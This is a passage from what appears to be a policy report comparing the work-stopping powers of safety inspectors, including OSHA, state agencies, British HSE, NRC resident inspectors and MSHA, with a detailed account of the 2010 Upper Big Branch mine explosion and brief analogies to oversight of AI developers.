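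The case also shows an advantage of going to court. The injunction specified each repair, required an outside expert's approval and had the company's consent, which left little to dispute afterward. Such an order suits a building that could stand for months or fall tomorrow, but it would be much less useful for a trench that the contractor plans to fill in by evening.

### How often OSHA goes to court

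Nobody seems to know how many injunctions OSHA gets. Testifying for GAO in *Occupational Safety and Health*, Crawford (1993) told a House subcommittee that OSHA lacked data on how often imminent dangers arise and on the consequences of its limited power. GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1994) reported that investigators could not find a suitable source for how often inspectors identify imminent dangers, how quickly they persuade employers to act, or how quickly courts issue orders. No later public count of notices, voluntary corrections or injunctions seems to exist.

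The nearest thing to a count comes from a survey for GAO's 1990 report. In May 1989 GAO sent a questionnaire to all of OSHA's field supervisors and a random third of its inspectors. GAO estimated that in fiscal 1988 inspectors found about 2,130 cases in which they believed workers had to be removed because of imminent danger. The margin of error was 976, giving a range of about 1,150 to 3,100. OSHA had about 800 active inspectors, so each found two or three such cases that year on average. The estimate relies on what inspectors recalled months later, and no judge had tested their accounts.

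If OSHA had gone to court in even a tenth of those cases, its lawyers would have filed about four petitions a week. GAO would very likely have had some data on that much litigation a few years later, but it had none. Court action is therefore almost certainly rare compared with the dangers inspectors think they find, but nobody knows whether it happens in one case in 20 or one in 500.

One explanation is that nearly all employers comply when an inspector asks. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court said Congress had expected this, with court orders for the "few instances" in which an employer refused. Employers have good reason to comply, because if one ignored an inspector's warning and a worker then died, the warning would be strong evidence of willfulness, and a willful violation of a safety standard that kills a worker is a crime. OSHA officials also thought they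 had enough authority, according to GAO, which had recommended in 1994 that the agency assess whether it needed more.

The other explanation is that inspectors seldom ask for an injunction because it would come too late. In the 1989 survey, 63% of inspectors strongly agreed that they should be able to shut down an operation in imminent danger without a court order. One complained that waiting for an order "exposes employees to the hazards for extended periods of time". About 10% of the inspectors who had found imminent dangers believed that workers had spent more than eight hours in danger on average, though some of that time may have been before the inspector arrived. In August 1990 GAO warned that an employer could put off correcting an imminent danger while OSHA obtained an order.

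Neither the inspectors nor the officials were neutral. The inspectors were asked whether they should have more power, which few people would turn down. The officials who said they had enough authority answered when Congress had shown little interest in expanding OSHA's coverage. The inspectors' evidence is probably better because they saw the hazards firsthand, but it long predates the current workforce.

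Some dangers also end before a judge could act. A crew can dig a trench, lay a pipe and refill the trench within a day. If an inspector asks the contractor to remove the workers at noon and the contractor refuses, there may be nothing left to enjoin by six o'clock. That case produces no injunction, and neither does one in which the contractor gets everyone out at once. To tell them apart, OSHA would have to record how long workers stayed in danger after the inspector asked for their removal.

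GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992) examined H.R. 3160, the House version of the reform bill that failed in the early 1990s. The bill would have created substantial new fines for employers who neither fixed an imminent danger nor removed their workers. OSHA would still have needed a judge to compel them, and GAO noted that the bill would not have given OSHA the authority that MSHA and at least eight states had. A large fine might persuade a contractor to clear a trench, but it would be less effective against one who expected to finish the job before anyone could collect.

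### A worker's right to refuse

Workers can sometimes protect themselves by refusing a dangerous task. The leading case began at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where parts traveled on overhead conveyors. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell. Maintenance workers had to clear the screen, usually by standing on its steel frames but sometimes by stepping on the mesh. Several had fallen partway through the mesh, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. Whirlpool began installing heavier mesh in 1973.

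On June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section of the old mesh. The company made some repairs and banned workers from stepping on the mesh or the frames. On July 7, two of his coworkers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, took their concerns about the screen to the maintenance superintendent. Two days later they asked the plant's safety director for the name and number of someone at OSHA. He told them they "had better stop and think," but he gave them the information, and Deemer contacted OSHA that day.

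The next night their foreman walked on some of the frames and then told the two men to work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's ban. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The Labor Department sued on their behalf, relying on one of its regulations, which protected workers who refused a task because they reasonably feared death or serious injury. Whirlpool argued that the regulation gave workers a power that Congress had denied even to inspectors in 1970. The Fifth Circuit had accepted a similar argument in Simpson's case.

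The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. It saw a large difference between an official who can close part of a factory and a worker who only steps away from a hazard. OSHA's inspectors can't be in every workplace around the clock, and the Court thought it would be odd for a law meant to prevent deaths to make workers risk their lives while they waited for help.

A worker who refuses a task must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would also have to conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time to remove it through OSHA's ordinary procedures. Where possible, the worker must first ask the employer to fix the problem.

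Even then, the right is a weak substitute for a closure order. A worker who refuses can't order coworkers out or make the employer repair anything. If a court later decides the worker acted unreasonably or in bad faith, the employer can fire or reprimand him. The regulation doesn't require employers to pay workers for the time they refuse to work, and the Court left open whether Deemer and Cornwell should get their six hours' wages. Miners sent out by a closure order are entitled to pay for at least the rest of the shift.

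Federal labor law also protects these workers. It lets employees strike over safety, and a good-faith walkout over abnormally dangerous conditions doesn't break a no-strike promise in a union contract. These protections are more useful to workers who act together than to one who acts alone.

A posted OSHA notice probably makes refusing to work less risky. The worker can point to an inspector who also thought the danger was serious, and the inspector will have told everyone about the right to refuse. The notice may therefore protect workers who can afford to lose the pay, even if OSHA never goes to court.

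The right to refuse dangerous work, when it works, protects workers by letting them walk away from the danger. Refusing to take part in a dangerous AI training run would not protect an engineer in this way if the harm could reach people outside the building, and the run could continue without him.

The Whirlpool case also shows how slow OSHA's ordinary enforcement can be. After the death, OSHA cited the company, proposed a $600 fine and called for the hazard to be fixed immediately. The company contested the citation, and OSHA's review commission upheld it nearly five years after the accident. The commission then gave Whirlpool another six months to make the screen safe.

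### Suing the Secretary to act

Workers can sue to make the Secretary seek an injunction. They ask for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a duty. Even if they win, the employer doesn't have to stop anything yet, because the writ only requires the Secretary to ask a judge for an injunction.

On May 19, 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, workers at the Maid-Rite meatpacking plant in Dunmore, Pennsylvania, sent OSHA what they called an imminent danger complaint. The company had issued masks and face shields, but the workers said it still made people work shoulder to shoulder. OSHA classed the complaint as "non-formal", which meant the agency would begin by exchanging documents with the company. The workers contacted OSHA again on May 27, June 2 and June 29. An inspector visited on July 9, 51 days after the complaint. OSHA's target was, and still is, to inspect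 an alleged imminent danger the same day or the next.

OSHA gave the company a day's notice of the visit, which it said was unusual but necessary to protect its staff from the virus. The workers thought the warning let the company make the plant look safer than it was. OSHA concluded from the inspection that there was no imminent danger, so it didn't ask for an injunction.

The workers sued on July 22. OSHA argued that they could sue only if an inspector had recommended an injunction and the Secretary had rejected the recommendation. While the case was pending, OSHA finished its investigation of the plant and decided not to issue a citation. The district court accepted OSHA's argument and dismissed the suit in March 2021. On that reading, workers would have no remedy when an inspector was wrong not to recommend an injunction, which might be when they need one most.

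OSHA had dropped the argument by the time of the appeal. In *Doe I v. Eugene Scalia* (2023), the Third Circuit called this a wise decision but did not rule on the point. It dismissed the suit because the Secretary can seek an injunction only during OSHA's enforcement proceedings, so once those end, workers can no longer sue the Secretary for failing to seek one. No federal appeals court had decided this question in the more than 50 years since Congress passed the Act, which suggests that workers rarely bring these suits.

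The ruling follows fairly naturally from the statute, but it gives OSHA a good deal of control over suits against it. The agency has six months from a violation to issue a citation. If it issues one and the employer contests it, the proceedings can last for years and a workers' suit can continue alongside them. If OSHA decides nothing is wrong and closes the case, the suit ends, even when the workers' complaint is that OSHA wrongly found no danger. The Third Circuit accepted that its reading left workers a narrow remedy and thought Congress had intended that. It decided the case on January 31, 2023, two years and eight months after the workers first wrote to OSHA.

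## Stop powers of field officials in other safety agencies

An inspector in California can close the pipe layer's trench on the spot, while an inspector in Texas has to ask for a court order. Texas leaves private workplaces to federal OSHA. California runs its own program, which under federal law must be at least as effective as OSHA's but may be stricter. Several states have used that freedom to let their inspectors stop work on the spot, a power Congress denied OSHA's inspectors in 1970. Washington calls its version an order of immediate restraint, and Oregon's inspectors post a "red warning notice".

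### Red tags in California

Under the California law reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 6325*, the state agency, Cal/OSHA, must issue an order prohibiting use when the condition of a place or machine is an imminent hazard to employees. The order forbids people to enter the place or use the machine, and it can cover only the immediate area of the hazard. An official attaches a conspicuous notice, which only Cal/OSHA can remove, and only after the employer has made the place or machine safe. People can enter with the agency's permission to fix the hazard.

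This Cal/OSHA order is similar to a mine inspector's closure order, but review is much faster. An employer who contests the order must get a hearing within 24 hours of asking, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, while Utah Power & Light, a mine operator, waited a week. However, Cal/OSHA holds the hearing itself, whereas a mine operator goes before an independent commission.

No statewide count of these orders seems to be public. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Enforcement Task Force Report to the Legislature* (2025) gives the longest series, which covers a task force that looks for employers who evade labor and tax laws. Its Cal/OSHA staff inspected 7,435 businesses from 2012 through 2022 and issued 183 orders, or one for every 41 businesses. In 2023 and 2024 they inspected 1,476 more and issued none. The earlier rate would have produced about 36,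 so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the inspectors' habits or the workplaces they visited had probably changed. Applying the earlier rate to the 6,803 inspections of all kinds that Cal/OSHA made in 2023 (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2025) gives about 170 orders a year, but this is little more than a guess because the task force issued none in 2023 or 2024.

Inspectors use the power far more often in shops that cut artificial stone for kitchen countertops. The stone is 85–95% crystalline silica, and breathing its dust causes silicosis, an incurable lung disease. By early 2026 California had confirmed 531 cases among countertop workers, 29 of whom had died. *Petition 609 to Revise 8 CCR § 5204* (Noth, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by Cal/OSHA staff, reports that inspectors issued orders at 25 of the 127 shops where they completed inspections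 between December 2023 and February 2026. Cal/OSHA's *FFY 2024 State OSHA Annual Report* (2025) lists 29 orders from 72 silica inspections that fiscal year.

These shops are unusually bad, but the wording of the state's silica rule probably matters too. Since December 2023, the rule has defined cutting this stone without effective wet methods, which use water to trap the dust, as an imminent hazard. The inspector doesn't have to predict when anyone will fall ill, which would be difficult because silicosis takes years to develop. The rule stretches the word "imminent" far enough to include failing to report a case of silicosis, and Cal/OSHA may issue an order for that too. In the Wyoming Fuel case, by contrast, the Review Commission wouldn't accept a methane reading in place of the inspector's own finding.

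A fixed criterion makes the inspector's decision easier but can miss the danger. Anyone can see that a saw is running dry, but it takes air sampling to tell whether a wet saw keeps the dust below the legal level. Noth and colleagues cite research on 63 workers in Georgia who used only wet methods, which found that 51% were still breathing silica at or above the federal limit. They also estimate that Cal/OSHA has inspected only about a tenth of California's 1,342 shops. They prefer a statewide ban on cutting and installing the material, but that decision belongs to the board that writes the state's safety standards, not to an inspector.

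### Britain's prohibition notices

British inspectors have used a broader power for half a century. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious personal injury. The injury doesn't have to be imminent, and nobody has to have broken a rule. The notice can take effect immediately or after a set period. Ignoring the notice is a crime, even if a tribunal later cancels it.

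An employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. The notice stays in force in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends it. No American judge can suspend a mine inspector's imminent-danger order while an appeal is pending.

In the Knife River case, the Review Commission asked only whether the mine inspector's conclusion had been reasonable at the time. British courts disagreed over whether the tribunal should do the same until the UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). In April 2013, inspectors on one of Chevron's North Sea installations decided that corrosion had made the stairs and gratings leading to the helicopter deck unsafe. Chevron later had the metalwork strength-tested ashore, and all of it passed except one panel, which an inspector had hit with a fire axe to see how corroded it was.

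The inspector argued that the tribunal should ignore these results because he couldn't have had them when he served the notice. Lady Black, writing for a unanimous court, disagreed. The tribunal had to decide whether the danger had really existed, using whatever evidence was available by the time of the appeal, and could cancel a notice even if the inspector had been fully justified in serving it. She added that inspectors might feel less inhibited about acting if they knew a tribunal could correct their mistakes. That may underestimate how much people mind losing, but her approach also distinguishes false alarms from bad decisions. When the Review Commission upholds an order as reasonable, by contrast, nobody has necessarily established whether the miners were in danger.

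Employers especially need this kind of appeal because a British inspector can't withdraw an immediate notice, even after seeing proof that it was wrong. The notice also goes on a public register, and a company can lose contracts as a result. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national inspectorate, waits five weeks before publishing a notice, partly to allow for appeals.

Appeals can be slow. In the Employment Tribunal's *Clancy Docwra Limited v Health and Safety Executive*, a contractor challenged a notice from June 2022. The tribunal heard the case 11 months later and canceled the notice. Since 2013, tribunals have handled these appeals like any other claim, according to HSE's *Employment tribunals*.

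HSE issued about 1,200 prohibition notices in 2024/25. It had issued about 1,800 the year before, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The 1979 total was 3,674, but that includes notices from local authorities and other agencies.

The most detailed national figures on appeals are old. From 1975 through 1982, British authorities issued about 110,000 notices and employers brought 868 appeals, of which 47 succeeded (Hansard, 1984). Most of these were improvement notices, which set a deadline for fixing a violation, and the records don't separate them from prohibition notices. The 5% success rate is weak evidence that inspectors were nearly always right, because many employers withdrew their appeals before a decision. Hansard's *prohibition and improvement notices* breaks down the 129 appeals of 1976 and 1977. Employers withdrew 88 of them. In the 41 that tribunals decided, employers won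 nine outright and got the notice modified in 14 more, so more than half of those who persisted gained something. They presumably had better cases than those who withdrew, so the true error rate remains unknown, as it does for American mines.

### Trucks, trains, meat, ships and oil platforms

Congress has also given stop powers to many federal officials outside mining. The table gives the main ones.

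| Official | What the official can stop | Test | Who reviews the decision | Who can order a wider stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside truck inspector | One truck or driver | Published lists of defects; limits on driving hours | The inspecting agency, if the carrier disputes the record | Federal truck-safety officials can shut down a carrier, with review within ten days |
| Railroad inspector | One car or locomotive; fast trains on a stretch of track | Federal equipment and track standards | A second inspector, then the head of the railroad agency | The head of the railroad agency, by emergency order |
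| Meat inspector | A batch of product, a piece of equipment or a production line | Rules on sanitation, contamination and humane handling | The inspector's supervisors | District managers can suspend inspection of a plant |
| Coast Guard captain of the port | A ship, a cargo transfer or traffic in a harbor | A violation, or the captain's judgment of the hazard | The district commander, then headquarters | The captain already has this power locally |
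| Offshore drilling inspector | One component or a whole platform | A national checklist | An appeals board in the Interior Department | Regional officials or the Secretary of the Interior |

Truck inspectors, most of whom work for the states, put about a fifth of the trucks they inspect out of service, which means nobody can drive the truck until it is fixed. An alliance of enforcement agencies sets the criteria, which are specific. For example, a truck fails if at least 20% of its brakes are defective. Two inspectors examining the same truck should usually agree, and a mistake typically delays the truck by some hours and makes a delivery late.

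The railroad procedure best addresses the complaint that a late victory is worthless. When an inspector finds that a freight car violates federal standards and is unsafe to run, the inspector issues a "special notice for repairs". If the railroad objects, the agency's regional administrator must immediately send a different inspector to look at the car. The car stays out of service until then, and the notice lapses if the second inspector finds the car fit. Such a rule would have helped Utah Power & Light. The procedure works because two inspectors looking at a cracked wheel will see much the same thing.

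Meat inspectors get much of their power from a law that bars slaughterhouses from selling meat across state lines without the federal mark of inspection. The Agriculture Department can close a slaughterhouse by refusing to apply the mark or by withdrawing its inspectors. An inspector on the floor can stop a line over contaminated carcasses, but the district office normally decides whether to suspend inspection of the whole plant.

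A measurable test can measure the wrong thing, as a dispute over ground beef shows. In 1999 the department tried to suspend inspection at Supreme Beef, a Texas company that had failed three rounds of tests for Salmonella bacteria. A federal judge stopped it, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2001. The statute was about conditions in the plant, and failing the tests didn't prove that the plant was unsanitary, because the bacteria could have arrived in the meat that Supreme Beef bought.

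The captain of the port, a senior Coast Guard officer with a large staff, can order a ship to anchor because of its condition or close an entire harbor as a hurricane approaches. The captain must judge when to use these powers, because no checklist settles it.

Offshore inspectors work from a checklist that sets the response to each problem, such as a missing safety valve. The response may be a warning, the shutdown of a component or the shutdown of the platform. An inspector can therefore halt a very expensive operation while exercising fairly little discretion.

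An order that stops a whole industry is harder to justify than an order to stop work at one site, because evidence of danger at one site is weak evidence about the others. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June, less than a month after the suspension began, federal judge Martin Feldman blocked it. He thought the department had failed to explain why an accident on one rig made all the others an immediate danger. Salazar issued a new order with fuller reasons in July and lifted it in October.

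### The inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors, usually two or more, at every operating nuclear power plant, where they work each day. The plant must give them office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, which makes them the nearest existing model for embedded evaluators at AI developers. They know their workplace better than any other official described here, but they can't order the plant to shut down or even to switch off a pump.

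An NRC resident inspector who sees something dangerous tells the plant's managers and calls a supervisor at the regional office. The regional office can send a special team or get the company to promise in writing to keep the plant shut until it has fixed the problem. If that isn't enough, a senior NRC official can issue an order to modify or suspend the plant's license. The order can take effect immediately if public safety requires it. The company can then demand a hearing and ask for the order's immediate effect to be lifted if the order rests on mere suspicion rather than adequate evidence.

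In most cases nobody needs to order a reactor to shut down, because the plant's license already sets the conditions for shutdown. The NRC and the company settle these terms years in advance, including which equipment must be working while the reactor runs and how long the company has to repair it. If one of two backup cooling systems fails, the limit is commonly 72 hours, after which the company's operators must begin shutting down the reactor. A resident inspector who finds such a system broken only has to make sure that the plant's staff have noticed and started counting the time.

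The NRC has used its formal power against dangers that a resident inspector could hardly have judged alone. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down because a computer program used to design their pipes had underestimated the stress an earthquake would put on them, an error that no one walking through the plants would have seen. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, which was not the fault of any single machine. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

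Sending the decision upward also gives the company more time to argue. In the fall of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by December 31, because similar reactors had developed cracks in the nozzles that pass through the steel lid. The owner wanted to wait for a planned refueling in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. When workers examined the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

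Davis-Besse suggests that leaders who hear directly from a company can give too much weight to its costs. It doesn't show that the resident inspectors should have had the power to order a shutdown. They had seen signs of the acid but hadn't understood what it was doing, and the specialists who did worry about the nozzles worked at headquarters.

### How far the pattern holds

Most of these officials can stop one thing, such as a truck or a production line, by applying a test that someone else could repeat. Usually only someone more senior can halt a whole company or industry. The second generalization is more reliable than the first. A roadside inspector can't shut down a trucking company, a railroad inspector can't close a railroad, and an offshore inspector who can shut a platform can't shut a neighboring one that falls under a different inspection.

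The test for using these powers is less consistent. Mine inspectors, British inspectors and captains of the port rely on their own judgment of a risk, and they have some of the strongest powers. A mine inspector can clear an entire mine if the danger extends that far. An order prohibiting use can close a countertop shop completely, and since the median shop has five employees, the shop is often the whole business.

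Nuclear plants are an exception of the opposite kind. The resident inspector has no power over a broken backup pump, even though the pump is a single object and the license sets exactly how long it can stay broken. One reason is that the license already requires the company to act. Another is that a hasty instruction to a reactor's operators could itself cause an accident, whereas parking a truck is nearly always safe.

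The consequences of a mistaken stop may explain which field officials have stop powers better than the size of the object does. A carrier can have its truck back on the road the same day, and a railroad can get a second opinion on its freight car almost at once. A reactor takes much longer to restart, and a region may need its electricity. But this explanation does not fit mines well, because one inspector's mistaken closure can last for weeks.

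## The Upper Big Branch explosion of 2010

In 2009 federal inspectors ordered people out of parts of the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia more than 50 times. On April 5, 2010, an explosion in the mine killed 29 miners, the most in any US coal mine disaster in almost 40 years. Massey Energy owned the mine and ran it through a subsidiary, Performance Coal Company. Four official inquiries blamed the company but disagreed about how much MSHA could have done to prevent the explosion.

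### From a spark to a coal dust explosion

The explosion began at the mine's longwall, a long face of coal. A machine called a shearer cuts the coal with rotating drums while hydraulic shields hold up the roof. Air has to flow across the face to carry away methane, and much of this air leaves through a tunnel at one end called the tailgate.

Page, Watkins and colleagues investigated the explosion for MSHA and published *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion* in December 2011. They concluded that methane had probably seeped from cracks in the floor and collected near the tailgate. The mine's roof plan required two rows of extra supports in that tunnel, but the company had installed only one. Part of the roof fell and restricted the airflow.

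Shortly before 3 p.m. the shearer was cutting into sandstone with worn bits, which probably left streaks of hot metal on the rock. Water sprays should have cooled the streaks, but seven nozzles were missing, and methane caught fire. Someone switched off the shearer and the crew began to leave. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of methane, which exploded.

That first explosion was small, but it threw coal dust into the air and ignited it. The burning dust carried the explosion through the mine and killed men as far as 5,000 feet away. Enough rock dust would have stopped the explosion near the tailgate. In a summary of the investigation, MSHA reported no evidence that the company had ever spread rock dust in the tailgate tunnel while mining this longwall. McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011), writing in *Upper Big Branch* for a panel appointed by West Virginia's governor,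 thought that good rock-dusting might not have prevented the first ignition but would have significantly reduced the number of deaths.

### Massey's rival explanation

In July 2010 Massey suggested that the explosion happened because methane or natural gas had suddenly poured through a massive crack in the mine's floor and overwhelmed the ventilation. The theory had some basis, because gas had burst from the floor in 2003 and 2004. MSHA specialists thought at the time that the gas had probably come from a pressurized reservoir in the rock.

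Massey told the miners' families that the crack was 100 to 150 feet long. Investigators measured it at 36 feet long and four or five inches deep, and found the rock beneath it undisturbed. They never detected methane coming from it, though they did find methane in other cracks behind the shields nearby. Both sides therefore thought that gas had come from the floor, and they disagreed mainly about how much.

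The traces of fire suggest that there was not much methane. According to McAteer and colleagues, a million cubic feet of methane would have sent flame across the whole longwall face, but dust samples showed that no flame had crossed it. Page and colleagues wrote that if methane alone had filled every area that burned, it would have done far more damage than they found. Many of their 1,803 dust samples also contained coke, which forms when coal dust burns.

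Massey called the sampling methods "faulty" and "unproven", citing a legal dispute over a 2001 explosion in Alabama. After that explosion, rescuers pumped 30 million gallons of water into the mine, and 88 tons of rock dust had gone in before anyone took samples. At Upper Big Branch, nobody added rock dust before the sampling.

MSHA also had an interest in the answer, but if anything, it should have made the agency's investigators more willing to accept Massey's theory, since an unforeseeable gas flood would have excused the agency as well as the company. McAteer, a former head of MSHA, harshly criticized both. His panel also rejected the theory and added that even a large gas flood would have been foreseeable after the earlier ones.

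### A mine that inspectors knew well

From 2000 through 2008, inspectors issued between 141 and 271 citations and orders a year at Upper Big Branch. They issued 517 in 2009 and another 124 by April 5, 2010, according to MSHA's review of its own conduct (MSHA 2012). Much of this increase may reflect more inspection. Inspectors spent 1,854 hours at the mine in 2009, nearly twice as many as in 2007, and citations and orders also nearly doubled between those years.

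Inspectors cited 50 unwarrantable failures by managers in 2009, compared with 29 in the previous nine years combined. More inspection can't explain the increase. Forty-eight of the 50 led to closure orders under the final stage of the section 104(d) sequence. MSHA's *Briefing by Department of Labor, Mine Safety and Health Administration on Disaster* (2010), prepared for President Obama, put the mine's rate of such orders at nearly 19 times the national rate. KPBS (2010) reported that Massey said the president had been misinformed about the company's record.

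The internal review also compared Upper Big Branch with other longwall mines by violations per 100 hours of inspection over the six months before the explosion.

| | All violations | Serious violations | Unwarrantable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Big Branch | 19.6 | 5.4 | 1.38 |
| Other longwall mines in the same MSHA district | 15.8 | 5.9 | 0.15 |
| All other US longwall mines | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.15 |

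Upper Big Branch had slightly fewer serious violations per hour than neighboring mines, but about nine times as many unwarrantable failures. Unusually strict local inspectors probably don't explain the difference, because inspectors from the same district also rated the neighboring mines. They seem to have considered this mine's managers much worse than those at the other mines.

A closure order in March 2010 stopped the mine's longwall for only about two days. On March 9, MSHA sent people to three sections of the mine at the same time to check the ventilation. At the longwall, a specialist found that the company had built a solid wall in the tailgate where the plan called for an adjustable opening. The wall kept fresh air out of the tailgate and sent it to other sections, and the specialist issued the order. On March 11 the company submitted a change to its ventilation plan, MSHA approved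 it the same day, and mining resumed after the day shift. The explosion started at the tailgate end of the same longwall 25 days later.

Even with the mine's record, MSHA had no power to keep the longwall closed once the company had corrected the airflow.

### How the company hid hazards

Giving advance notice of a mine inspection is a crime, but miners told Page and colleagues that it was routine at Upper Big Branch. Guards reported an inspector's arrival, and dispatchers called the foremen underground. Crews hung ventilation curtains more tightly or redirected air to the section the inspector was about to visit, which left less air for miners elsewhere. If a foreman couldn't fix a hazard in time, he shut the section down so the inspector would not see it operating.

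In October 2011 a jury convicted Hughie Stover, the subsidiary's head of security, of lying to investigators about this practice. He had told them that company policy forbade such warnings, but he had ordered guards to give them. The jury also convicted him of obstructing justice by telling a miner to get rid of documents.

The company also kept two sets of records. Federal rules required it to list every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners could read, but managers recorded some hazards only in internal production and maintenance reports, which inspectors did not see. Those reports mentioned the removal of water sprays from the shearer. The company underreported injuries too. It told MSHA its 2009 injury rate was 5.81 per 200,000 hours worked, but an audit after the explosion put the rate at 10.24, about two and a half times the national average.

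Miners could have told inspectors what was happening, but nobody had complained to MSHA about the mine since June 2006. Many feared for their jobs. One foreman reportedly lost shifts for delaying production by an hour or two to patch leaks in the ventilation. Another heard the mine superintendent pass on a threat from the subsidiary's president to "get rid of every one of you" if a crew did not start producing coal.

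An embedded evaluator at an AI developer would already be inside the building, so a guard at the gate could not give much warning. But the evaluator would still rely on the developer's records and on employees who were willing to talk.

Concealment is only part of the explanation. In the four months before the explosion, company examiners made hundreds of entries in the official book showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected. Inspectors had access to these entries, but MSHA's internal review found that they had not used them effectively.

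### Contested citations and a computer error

Upper Big Branch nearly received a pattern-of-violations notice, which would have made it easier for inspectors to close areas. In December 2007 MSHA warned the company that it had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30%. The rate fell from 11.6 to 5.7 per 100 inspection hours in the first three months of 2008, so the company avoided a notice. Serious problems later returned.

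Contesting citations also helped the company, because the old rule on final citations still applied. The company contested 97% of the mine's serious citations in 2007, according to the briefing for Obama. The average contested citation took more than 500 days to resolve. When the mine exploded, 366 of its violations were still awaiting a decision, some from 2006.

A programming error then kept the mine off MSHA's list of potential pattern violators in the screening that covered the two years to August 2009. The program had left out eight citations, and the agency discovered the mistake a week after the explosion.

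This error probably mattered less than it seems. Inclusion on the list would normally have brought another warning, not a notice. MSHA told Obama that the mine would have avoided a notice because it cut its serious violations by more than 30% in late 2009. Even when the program worked, its rules let a mine with a terrible record avoid a notice easily.

### What inspectors missed

MSHA's district for southern West Virginia covered 28% of the country's underground coal mines, and many of its inspectors were new. A trainee needs about two years to become a full inspector. The people who led the regular inspections of Upper Big Branch had between 13 and 52 months' experience at MSHA, and all but one had joined after the mine disasters of 2006. MSHA expected inspectors to follow more than 4,500 pages of instructions. It also used its ventilation and roof specialists to help complete mandatory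 inspections, which left them less time to advise.

In December 2009, MSHA approved the requirement for extra roof supports in the tailgate. Inspectors visited the tailgate four times after that, and none of them cited the missing row of supports.

They also failed to recognize how little rock dust the company was using. Some followed outdated sampling procedures that skipped newly mined areas. In older parts of the mine they followed MSHA's procedures and judged the dust by eye, although studies had shown this to be unreliable. Even when an inspector took a sample, the laboratory needed two or three weeks to return a result, by which time miners had moved on. Government researchers had spent more than 20 years developing a meter that could test the dust on the spot, but no US coal mine was using it.

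After the 2004 gas outburst, the agency's specialists recommended more airflow on the longwall and several other precautions. The district, which had a series of temporary managers at the time, never made the company adopt these measures. When the company submitted a new ventilation plan in 2009, the staff who reviewed it didn't know about the earlier outbursts.

The district also failed to use some of its tougher penalties. Eight violations at the mine met the criteria for review as "flagrant", a category that carries fines of up to $220,000, but the district sent none of them to headquarters. Because it was short of staff, it also did not investigate six cases in which managers might have knowingly broken the law.

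### Could better enforcement have prevented it?

The inquiries reached different conclusions partly because they differed in scope. MSHA's internal review compared its staff's actions with the agency's procedures. The Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) then evaluated that review and also considered whether better enforcement would have prevented the explosion. The head of NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, chose the panel's four members.

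| Inquiry | Findings about the company | Findings about MSHA |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's panel, May 2011 (McAteer and colleagues) | It failed to ventilate the mine, spread enough rock dust or maintain the water sprays | It did not use all its powers or see how the hazards fitted together |
| MSHA's investigation, December 2011 (Page and colleagues) | It put production ahead of safety and concealed hazards | Advance notice and intimidation of miners made its inspections less effective |
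| Internal review, March 2012 (MSHA) | It broke basic safety rules and hid violations | Its staff departed from procedures, but there was no evidence that this caused the explosion |
| NIOSH panel, March 2012 (Independent Assessment Panel) | It caused the explosion | Timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it |

The NIOSH panel did not think inspectors could have prevented the first ignition, because the shearer's bits and sprays can wear out or clog soon after an inspection. But an inspector who enforced the roof plan could have made the roof fall less likely, and with normal airflow the methane would not have built up. Inspectors could also have made the company treat the coal dust or stop mining. The panel pointed out that the company could not have hidden the missing roof supports or the coal dust that lay throughout the mine.

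This is the best argument against blaming the whole failure on deception. The panel may still have been too optimistic about what the company would have done after a citation. The company's managers often improved conditions for an inspector's visit and then let them slip. A row of roof supports would probably have stayed in place once installed, but miners have to keep spreading rock dust as new coal dust settles.

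### After the explosion

MSHA began sending teams on surprise "impact inspections" of mines with poor records or particular safety concerns. By the end of 2011 it had carried out 387 of them and found almost 7,700 violations, or about 20 per visit, though these figures don't show whether the mines became safer. MSHA also required more rock dust throughout coal mines and divided the overstretched district in two.

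In November 2010 the Labor Department asked a federal court for an injunction against an entire mine, Freedom Energy Mining's No. 1 mine in Pike County, Kentucky, which also belonged to a Massey subsidiary. Section 108 of the 1977 Mine Act lets the Secretary of Labor do this when a pattern of violations creates a continuing hazard, but the department had never used that power before. It went to court because it wanted to change how the whole mine operated, not just clear dangerous areas. Massey soon announced that it would close the mine, and the case ended in an agreed court order.

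The administration also asked Congress for the power to subpoena documents, for felony penalties for knowing violations of key safety laws, and for full pay for miners idled by withdrawal orders. A mine-safety bill named after Senator Robert Byrd won a majority in the House in December 2010, but it failed because the fast-track procedure its sponsors had chosen required two-thirds. Supporters introduced a new version in 2011, but Congress did not pass it.

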